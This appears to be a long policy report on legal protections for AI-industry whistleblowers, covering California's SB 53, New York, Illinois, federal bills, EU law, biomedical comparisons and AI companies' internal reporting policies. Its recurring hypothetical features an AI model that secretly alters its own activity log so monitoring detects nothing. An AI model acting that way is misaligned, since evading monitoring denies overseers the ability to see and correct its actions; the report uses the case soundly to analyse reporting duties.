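SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, a stricter bill called SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom then commissioned the expert study by Bommasani and colleagues, which discussed protecting a broad group of workers and covering reports of risks that don't involve breaking the law.

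As it stood in April 2025, SB 53 would have protected all employees of the largest developers, whatever their duties, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It covered reports of what the bill then called "critical risks", which included any sufficiently harmful cyberattack, even one that a person directed. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people, higher than in the final law. Employees could also report false or misleading statements about how a company managed such risks. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

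The largest cuts came on 5 September, a week before the legislature finished with the bill. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns, and they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited protection to employees with safety duties, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly sent the bill back to committee because the changes were so substantial, as the chair explained in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

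It is unclear who asked for each change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The legislature released letters sent to its committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener's staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity.

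### Arguments over the narrow scope

LawAI criticises many of the limits but sees one advantage in them, because people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a catastrophic risk and their reports should therefore be better informed. An official who has to assess hundreds of alarming but mistaken letters may miss a real warning. This is a reasonable argument for treating an engineer who builds billing software differently from a safety tester, at least when no one has broken the law. But it is a weak reason to exclude contractors, since a company that hires an outside specialist to look for dangerous abilities in a model has already decided that she is qualified to recognise them.

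Gandhi defended the limits on other grounds. He argued that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly, and companies may lose trade secrets or be drawn into public disputes. But SB 53 already reduces that risk by not protecting statements to the press and by exempting covered employees' reports to the state from California's public records law. The law does not protect contractors even if they write confidentially to the attorney general, which would expose far less than going to a newspaper.

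Business groups wanted an even narrower scope. In the letter that California Legislature quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry. They preferred to protect only reports of illegal acts, so that companies could tell which reports the law protects. They added that researchers working on something new may honestly disagree about what is risky, which is a real difficulty. But they also argued that existing laws, such as the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, already cover dangers to public health. That act mainly protects people who report fraud affecting shareholders, so an employee who feared a biological attack would have to present her fear as a securities problem, as under the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

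Both sides complain that the definition of catastrophic risk is vague. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called it overreaching and open to subjective interpretation, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects companies to exploit the vagueness in court by reading each phrase narrowly. The industry would protect only reports of illegal acts, while Luskin would drop the threshold for deaths and damage. Either change would make the law easier for employees to understand, but only Luskin's would help them report dangers that are not yet illegal.

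The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors and cover safety hazards generally. The experience of those industries suggests that companies can operate under broader protections. It is unclear how well officials would handle AI reports, because AI has few equivalents to the detailed standards that a railway inspector can use to assess a damaged track.

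### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The state chose to rely on its existing whistleblower statute for AI employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is considerably broader than SB 53. It protects current and former employees and individual independent contractors in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person.

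Before going to a public body, a New York worker must generally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when she reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy evidence. Once the RAISE Act is in force, she should also be able to report breaches of its requirements as violations of law. New York's AI workers have stronger protection than California's because of a law that isn't specific to AI, even though Governor Kathy Hochul's office had proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

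Illinois also has a broad general statute, the Illinois Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025 it has covered reports of violations of state or federal law and of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. An employee who reports a breach of SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, can rely on the act once SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The act requires a good-faith belief, which is usually easier to show than a reasonable one because it depends more on the employee's honesty than on the strength of her evidence.

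### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has no comparable law for private AI workers. Senator Grassley's bill, S. 1792, would create one. He introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators, and the six sponsors divide equally between the two parties. U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it applies to nearly any business that pays someone for work. A radiographer could therefore use it to report a hospital's dangerous AI scanner, although the bill excludes common products with AI inside them, such as word processors. It covers three subjects:

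- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it;
- a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether the threat is to national security or to the public's health or safety.

The worker must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports falls into one of these groups. The third group covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, so a worker who reports a danger on the day she finds it may have no failure to report yet. A court might read the provision broadly enough to protect her, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

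The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the federal law that protects government employees. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet this standard. For example, Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were endangering the public. Her warnings included a rise in accidents on a parkway where often only two officers were on patrol. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and in 2010 accepted some of her warnings as disclosures of a substantial and specific danger.

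The biological weapons tester should be able to meet this test, because she can describe a particular model, its weakness and the harm that could follow. Jacob Coxon's warning to the New York City Council about AI systems with unwanted goals might be too general. Even if he is right, a court could struggle to say when the harm would occur or how likely it is. The federal test is much easier to meet than SB 53's, but people with a concrete finding are still more likely to meet it than people with a well-founded general fear.

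Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an unofficial tracker, lists no progress on the bill after the day of its introduction. The amendment to the annual defence bill that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted on 24 June 2026 may have better prospects, because Congress almost always passes that bill. The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which in the Senate means that it is on file and senators may take it up later. Senators submitted more than 200 other amendments to the defence bill that day, so filing one is a small step. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also credited it with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already included them.

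The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### Other federal proposals and the future of SB 53

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much larger proposal as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows much of its whistleblower section from Grassley's bill. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law or related rules. It leaves out the substantial and specific dangers that his bill covers, as well as security lapses that break no law.

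The draft might still protect warnings about dangers, because it also covers disclosures described in the statute for federal employees, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A worker at an AI company could argue that Congress meant her to have the same right. Her employer could answer that those rules were written for government staff and make little sense in a private company. If the drafters want to protect such warnings, they could avoid this dispute by copying Grassley's sentence.

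The draft matters especially in California, where it could remove existing whistleblower protection. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). General laws would survive, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk is more likely to be overridden because it applies only to AI developers, although California could argue that it regulates employment, not model development. If that argument failed and the cross-reference proved useless, a safety tester in California would lose her protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. She would gain protection for reporting breaches of the draft's new federal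 safety duties.

Grassley's bill has no provision displacing state law, so Californians could use it alongside SB 53. Three newer proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December 2026. All three centre on a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Employees might find it easier to approach an evaluator on site than an outside agency, but they would still need legal protection for doing so.

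In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, the San Francisco Public Press reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

### The European Union

European law protects a very wide group of people, but it covers reports on a narrower range of subjects than New York's law does. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Before then, people who reported an AI problem were generally protected only if they could connect it to another field that the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection.

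The directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work. This includes employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. People who help the reporter are covered too, as are colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks SB 53's lack of similar protection for families could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

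The report must concern a breach of EU law, which can be an unlawful act, a failure to act, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the report can concern a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. Her motives are irrelevant, so a company cannot defeat her claim by showing that she disliked her manager.

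A danger therefore has to involve a breach, and the AI Act makes some dangers into breaches. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health, safety and security. If the tester's company sold its model in Europe without dealing with the biological weapons problem, she could report a failure to reduce a systemic risk without having to predict how many people might die.

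This approach works only where the AI Act applies. The act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and most of its duties for model providers apply only if a company places a model on the European market. An employee worried about a model that her company uses only for its own research might have no breach to report.

Member states may go further than the directive, and France has done so. French law protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest in good faith and without direct payment, even if no law has been broken. An employee of Mistral AI, a leading European developer based in Paris, could therefore report a dangerous model without identifying a breach of the AI Act.

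## What counts as a reportable problem in biomedicine

Suppose two women in California each discover a problem at work. One tests models for safety at a large AI company and finds that a model doing routine internal work altered its own activity log so that the monitoring software detected nothing unusual. Nobody was harmed. The other coordinates a drug trial at a hospital. One of her patients developed liver failure, which nobody had expected from the drug, and the trial file doesn't mention it.

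The coordinator can cite many more rules than the tester can. But those rules serve different purposes, and if a danger falls outside all of them, she may have no more protection than an engineer at an AI company.

### Research misconduct

The federal rule on research misconduct is Part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2024, and institutions must apply the new version to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines the three forms of misconduct as follows:

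- Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them.
- Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research.
- Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. The 2024 version expressly leaves out disputes over authorship and the reuse of one's own text.

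Falsification includes "omitting" data, and clinical research records can be part of the research record. If the coordinator's file leaves out the liver failure, that could therefore be falsification even if every figure in the file is correct.

Whether the omission was falsification depends on how it happened. To find that the trial's doctor committed misconduct, the hospital must prove that the omission departed significantly from accepted practice among researchers in the field, and that he acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than not. A researcher is reckless if he is indifferent to a known risk of falsification. A doctor who knew that his assistant had left out reactions before, and never checked her work again, might meet that test. Several people who commented on the draft rule asked for examples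 that would distinguish reckless from careless supervision, but the final definition contains none.

Honest errors and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error, then dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary. If a trial's doctor fails to record a patient's treatment at another hospital because the hospital never told him about it, he has not committed misconduct, however dangerous the omission may be for other patients.

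The coordinator can make an allegation without knowing which explanation is right. Under Part 93, she acts in good faith if she reasonably believes the allegation, given the information she has, and does not recklessly disregard evidence against it. The institution must then establish what the doctor intended. If he deliberately destroys the records after learning of the allegation, that is itself evidence of misconduct. Part 93 normally covers only the six years before an allegation, but this limit does not apply if the misconduct could seriously affect public health or safety, as hiding a liver reaction might.

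The definition protects the accuracy of research, so a researcher can harm people without committing research misconduct if he honestly reports what he did. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, other laws cover the ethical treatment of people and animals, financial wrongdoing, crimes and retaliation against whistleblowers. A technician who sees a colleague handling a dangerous virus without protective equipment has no research misconduct to report either.

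The Tuskegee syphilis study shows how much the Part 93 definition of misconduct can exclude. From 1932 to 1972, the Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama without properly treating them, and published results in medical journals. Withholding treatment would not in itself meet the definition. When Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally in 1966, the federal regulations that would forbid such a study today did not exist. He was in much the same position as an AI employee who reports a danger that no rule prohibits. The study continued until he took the story to a journalist in 1972.

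Part 93 would not help the AI tester. It covers only biomedical and behavioural research for which an institution receives or seeks Public Health Service support, so it would not apply to a company's privately funded AI tests. A model's evasion of monitoring is also not in itself a false research result, although if her manager removed the episode from a safety report, that would meet Part 93's definition of falsification.

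### Dangers to public health or safety

Biomedical staff also have a law that protects warnings about dangers, although Congress did not write it for biomedicine. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* began as a pilot programme in 2013 and became permanent in 2016. It forbids retaliation against employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of any of these:

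- serious mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- waste of federal money on a large scale;
- abuse of authority in connection with such a contract or grant;
- a breach of any law or regulation that relates to one;
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

The coordinator can rely on this law if her hospital runs the trial with a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. NIH's *4.1.39 Whistleblower Protections*, a section of its grants policy, requires grant recipients to tell employees about these rights in writing. Unlike an allegation of research misconduct, a report under section 4712 can succeed even if the doctor made an honest mistake.

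Zuckerman Law's guide, *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees*, explains that to show a danger is "substantial and specific", an employee should state the nature and likelihood of the harm and when it may occur. The appeals court used essentially the same factors in the case of Teresa Chambers, the US Park Police chief. The coordinator can name the drug, the injury and the patients due to take the next dose, though she may struggle to estimate the likelihood from one case.

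The AI tester has more to explain, because a failed safeguard does not yet endanger anyone in particular. She might be unable to describe a specific harm if the model only sorted documents, but she could say who might be hurt and how if it could change the software that controls a hospital's equipment. She would not need to show that anyone had already been injured, since the law covers dangers as well as harm.

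### Whether section 4712 covers AI companies

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues pointed out that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard, covers only government employees. They do not mention section 4712, which applies the same standard to the staff of private contractors and whose text does not exclude AI companies.

An AI employee must first show that her company is a federal contractor, subcontractor or grant recipient. Several large AI companies do business with the government. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements for the Defense Department's "large AI contractors." A parallel statute, section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, applies to contractors to that department and to NASA. Neither law requires the employee to work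 on the government contract, so a tester who has never dealt with a federal customer could be protected because her company's sales team has one.

Her employer would find it hard to argue under section 4701 that the danger must be related to the contract. The section lists misconduct linked to Defense Department contracts in one item, misconduct linked to NASA contracts in another, and dangers to public health or safety in a separate item that doesn't mention contracts. Section 4712 is slightly less clear because it puts everything in one sentence. But it mentions a contract or grant when describing mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law, and not when describing dangers.

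SHRM's *Retaliation claim law protecting defense contractor whistleblowers cannot go forward* describes a 2023 ruling by a federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. A linguist for a defence contractor in Baghdad lost her job after reporting that a drunken colleague had shoved her in a bar. She argued that the shove was an assault and therefore a violation of law. The court ruled against her because the violation had no connection with the contract, such as an effect on the services her employer provided. It did not decide whether a danger to the public must also be connected with the contract. The law's wording suggests that it need not be, but an AI employee who relied on that wording could still face a long argument in court.

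The form of the government's agreement may also matter. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a $200 million "other transaction" agreement, which the department uses for prototypes and which is legally different from a procurement contract. Section 4701 defines a contractor as someone an agency has awarded a contract and a grantee as someone it has awarded a grant, but does not mention other transactions. A company whose only federal business took this form could argue that section 4701 does not protect its employees.

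Both laws exclude reports about the activities of intelligence agencies, and reports of anything an employee discovers while providing services to one. They don't authorise anyone to disclose classified information. They also limit who may receive a report:

- members of Congress and representatives of its committees;
- inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress;
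- federal employees who oversee the contract or grant;
- the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies;
- courts and grand juries;
- people in the company who are responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct.

The list excludes journalists. It also excludes any government AI expert who has no responsibility for the contract, even one who would understand the report best.

These laws could protect many AI employees who report dangers that California's law leaves out because they are lawful and too small to count as catastrophic. If a tester's company has an ordinary federal contract, section 4712 or 4701 should protect her when she reports such a danger to an inspector general. A nondisclosure agreement cannot remove this protection, because neither law allows employees to waive these rights. Federal agencies must also ensure that contractors inform their staff of these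 rights in writing.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Senate bill, would protect people who report dangers that break no law. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, considers this a particularly significant part of the bill. Employees of federal contractors may already have much of that protection, but the bill would still help former employees, independent contractors and people whose companies have no federal contract. Employees would also no longer need to find out what their company sells to the government, and on what terms, before they report.

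### Privately funded drug companies

Most serious problems at a drug company probably break some rule, because Food and Drug Administration regulations cover private trials, manufacturing and side-effect reporting. A Californian who reports a breach of those regulations to the government can use section 1102.5, no matter who pays for the research.

An employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule has much less legal protection. LawAI explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, and that Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and subjects. The Food Safety Modernization Act, for example, protects food company employees, but Congress has passed no equivalent for drug company employees.

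In 1975, Grace Pierce, a doctor who led research at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, refused to continue developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine intended partly for infants and children. It contained a large amount of saccharin, a sweetener that scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

In Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a company may not fire an employee for a reason that violates a clear mandate of public policy, but it ruled against Pierce, the doctor who had sued. The judges saw a disagreement between doctors over an unsettled risk, and the drug still needed regulatory clearance before anyone could test it on people. They wrote that the case would have been very different if the regulator had refused clearance and Ortho had insisted on human tests, but Pierce had objected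 before the regulator made a decision.

New Jersey, where many drug companies have offices, passed a whistleblower statute in 1986. It protects employees who object to practices they reasonably believe conflict with "a clear mandate of public policy" on public health or safety. Someone in Pierce's position would still have to identify the source of that mandate. New York and Illinois are among the few states that protect reports of substantial and specific dangers more directly, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI employees.

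Section 4712 may cover some drug companies that finance all their research privately, because they can still be federal contractors. Medicaid generally will not pay for a brand-name drug unless its maker offers it to the Department of Veterans Affairs through a federal supply contract. A start-up with no drug on the market usually has no such contract.

A scientist at a Californian start-up of that kind probably has no statutory protection if she reports a danger to patients that breaks no rule. Some AI employees are better off in this respect, because SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks even if the company has broken no law.

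### The tester and the coordinator compared

The table again uses the AI tester and the trial coordinator as examples. In these examples, the AI company has an ordinary contract with a civilian federal agency, and NIH funds the trial. Each woman reports to the relevant agency's inspector general, who can receive reports under all the statutes listed.

| Situation | AI tester | Trial coordinator |
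|---|---|---|
| The organisation failed to report the problem | Section 1102.5, if she reasonably believes that SB 53 required a report; section 4712, if she can describe a substantial and specific danger | Sections 1102.5 and 4712 |
| The organisation reported it, but the danger persists and breaks no rule | Section 4712 on the same condition; SB 53, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Section 4712, if she can describe a substantial and specific danger |
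| The organisation failed to report it, and the reporter is a self-employed contractor | No clear protection, unless a court treats her as an employee | The same, although Part 93 tells institutions to protect anyone who alleges research misconduct in good faith |

**The organisation failed to report.** The tester can cite SB 53, but she has to interpret it. According to LawAI, a frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The tester's model altered its log during routine work, so the remaining question is whether the episode demonstrates that risk. The company may argue that the model was too weak to do much damage.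 Section 1102.5 still protects the tester if she had reasonable cause to think otherwise.

Federal rules require the doctor running a drug trial to keep accurate case histories and to tell the drug's sponsor immediately about any serious adverse event, whether or not he thinks the drug caused it. A trial coordinator who sees that a patient's liver failure is missing from the file can therefore report a violation without working out whether the drug is dangerous. Biomedicine's advantage over AI is largest here, because regulators decided before the trial began which events doctors must record, which makes a gap in the file a reportable problem in itself. AI regulators could do something similar by requiring developers to log every case in which a model evades monitoring, whatever the apparent risk.

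**The organisation reported, but the danger persists.** Suppose the AI company notifies the state on time but leaves the model running under the same monitoring. It has met its reporting duty, and LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The tester can report a violation if the company's published safety framework promised a stronger response. Otherwise she depends on SB 53's narrow protection for warnings of catastrophe or on section 4712. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit her case well because, as Bullock and Arnold explain, it covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger.

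The coordinator loses much of her advantage if the hospital corrects the file and the sponsor informs the regulator, but the trial continues at the same dose because its doctors believe the benefits outweigh the risk. If she disagrees, Part 93 treats the dispute as a difference of opinion. An ethics review board may approve a trial only if the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, so she could argue that the trial no longer meets this condition. Her argument would be weak if the board had considered the liver failure and let the trial continue.

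Section 4712 is then her main protection. Its wording does not require a danger to be connected to a particular grant, so it should cover her even in a trial that a drug company pays for, as long as her hospital receives federal grants for other work. At a private clinic with no federal money, she would be in the same position as the scientist at the start-up.

**The reporter is a contractor.** A self-employed tester or coordinator may not qualify for protection under California's provisions, which cover employees, or under section 4712, which covers employees of a contractor. Part 93 defines a complainant more broadly, as any individual who alleges research misconduct in good faith, and requires institutions to take reasonable steps to protect complainants. But it gives them no right to sue, and it would not help a coordinator who had reason to suspect only an honest mistake.

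Drug companies often hire contract research organisations to run their trials, and AI companies hire specialist firms to test their models. If such a firm is a subcontractor on federally funded work, section 4712 protects its staff from retaliation by the firm, but may not protect them from retaliation by the company that hired it.

In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* (available on FindLaw), Barry Angeline trained federal disaster staff in Puerto Rico for a company at the bottom of a chain of subcontractors. He reported mismanagement, and the main contractor later told him he was off the project. The court held that section 4712 lets employees sue their own employer or, at most, a company with similar authority over them. It allowed Angeline's case to continue because the main contractor had not shown that it lacked such authority.

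An AI company that cuts off a testing firm's access after an unwelcome report could argue that it ended a business relationship and didn't fire anyone. A drug company could argue the same after replacing a research organisation. The detailed rules that apply to the coordinator's work would make it easier for her to show that she had reported a real violation, but they would not give her a claim against the drug company.

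## Reporting inside the organisation

The AI tester whose model altered its own log and the coordinator whose trial file omits a liver failure would both probably start by telling someone at work. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites 2021 figures showing that about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had first raised the problem internally. Starting internally makes sense because a colleague may know of an innocent explanation, and a manager can delay a launch the same day. The risk is that the report reaches the people it embarrasses.

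American universities and hospitals handle research fraud cases under a federal procedure that fixes the stages and most of the deadlines. California requires the largest AI companies to have an internal reporting process but lets them design most of it.

### SB 53's internal process

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees, roughly those with safety duties, can report anonymously. The text that AGORA reproduces sets these terms:

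- The employee must believe in good faith that she is reporting a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers.
- Every month, the company must tell her how its investigation is going and what it has done about her report.
- At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the duty to share it with that person falls away, although the law does not forbid the company from doing so.

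To send monthly updates, the company must be able to write to someone whose name it doesn't know, so a box for unsigned letters would not be enough. LawAI thinks most highly of the quarterly reports because they let directors check the channel itself. Because these reports are only quarterly, though, a company could release the model that worried the tester before its directors heard about her report. SB 315 in Illinois will require a similar channel, also with monthly updates.

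The process is open to some employees who would not be protected from retaliation for using it. Suppose the tester honestly believes that her model could also deceive the monitoring systems of a power company, but has little evidence for this beyond one altered log. Her good faith entitles her to use the channel, but protection from retaliation depends on the stricter test of reasonable cause. If the company worked out who she was and fired her, and a court then found her fear unreasonable, she would have no claim under SB 53. Legislators could fix this by using the good-faith test for protection as well.

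The company might well work out who the tester was. LawAI points out that nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops an employer from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and that the search is easier if only covered employees can use the channel. Even if software hides her name and computer, the report shows that its author knew about the altered log, which perhaps five people saw. A ban on trying to identify her would therefore help more than better encryption.

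SB 53 also doesn't define a "reasonable" process. A company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be accused in a report. LawAI expects either arrangement to discourage reports. The law implies that the company will investigate but sets no deadline or quality standard for the investigation. Its penalties of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting an incident, but not a poor internal channel.

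SB 53 does not require the company to open the channel to employees without safety duties. LawAI reasons that if they do use it to report a breach of law, California's general whistleblower statute should protect them, because the report goes to someone with authority to investigate the breach.

### What the companies have written

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies have disclosed the following about their internal channels, though some details of Anthropic's channels date from December 2025.

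| Company | What outsiders can read | Who receives a report about AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, revised in January 2026 | The compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework, but not its general whistleblowing policy | The executive responsible for the framework, or the company's president if the report is about that executive |
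| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but no policy of its own | Various contacts that the code lists for all concerns |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct, but not the full policy | Under rules still in preparation, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| xAI | No policy | Not public |

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), a month before news broke about its exit paperwork. It published a three-page policy that October and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns" and treats them very differently.

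If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns a team, which gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The reporter should get an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving harassment or retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished her for reporting.

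If an OpenAI employee reports an AI safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that the company has already considered the concern properly, or they may send it higher up. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline but promises to tell the employee when the review is over.

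The distinction is sensible because people often disagree about how dangerous a model is without anyone having done anything wrong, and a disciplinary investigation would be a poor way to settle such disagreements. But some reports belong in both categories. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and OpenAI counts breaches of law as misconduct. The compliance team's choice of category could therefore determine whether anyone formally investigates.

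The policy also defines good faith as a "reasonable belief". An employee who makes a sincere but unreasonable mistake may therefore have no protection under either the policy or the law.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, and finds that it wholly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The nonprofit also lists SB 53 requirements that the policy doesn't mention, including continuing monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. It found no way to appeal against an outcome. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but employees couldn't tell from the policy.

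Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Employees can report anonymously through an outside firm's software. When Anthropic first published the policy in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role then held by co-founder Jared Kaplan. A version from early 2026 added more channels and a way for unsure employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic has also committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy, which AIWI considers a first among leading AI companies.

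**Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.** Google's code of conduct lists contacts for all kinds of concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta is preparing a route for confidential or anonymous reports of catastrophic risks and of breaches of its AI safety framework. The final recipients would include the chief AI officer, who may have approved the decision an employee is questioning. In answers collected for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but did not make it public. The company has also said that employees may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

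The institute scored the policies out of ten on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. These figures are a rough guide at best. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so xAI's score is low partly because it disclosed little, while Google's score depends heavily on its own survey answers. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy.

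The items on which all five companies scored zero are more informative. No company showed that it measures whether its channel works, has an outside body certify the channel, or monitors for retaliation for a year after a case closes.

### Whether employees trust the channels

The evidence on this is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's internal system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One former insider believed that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting. In a separate anonymous survey, an employee wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures at all.

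AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. Some interviews probably also predate the newer policies. But the companies could easily correct a false impression by publishing surveys of their own staff, and none has done so. Employees don't seem to have much faith in reporting to the government either. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which no respondent from a leading lab was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns.

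A company's conduct probably influences its staff more than its policy does. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the company obtained an emergency arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had published a critical memoir. She faces $50,000 for each breach of a promise not to disparage the company. The Future of Life Institute concluded that such enforcement undermines Meta's written protections.

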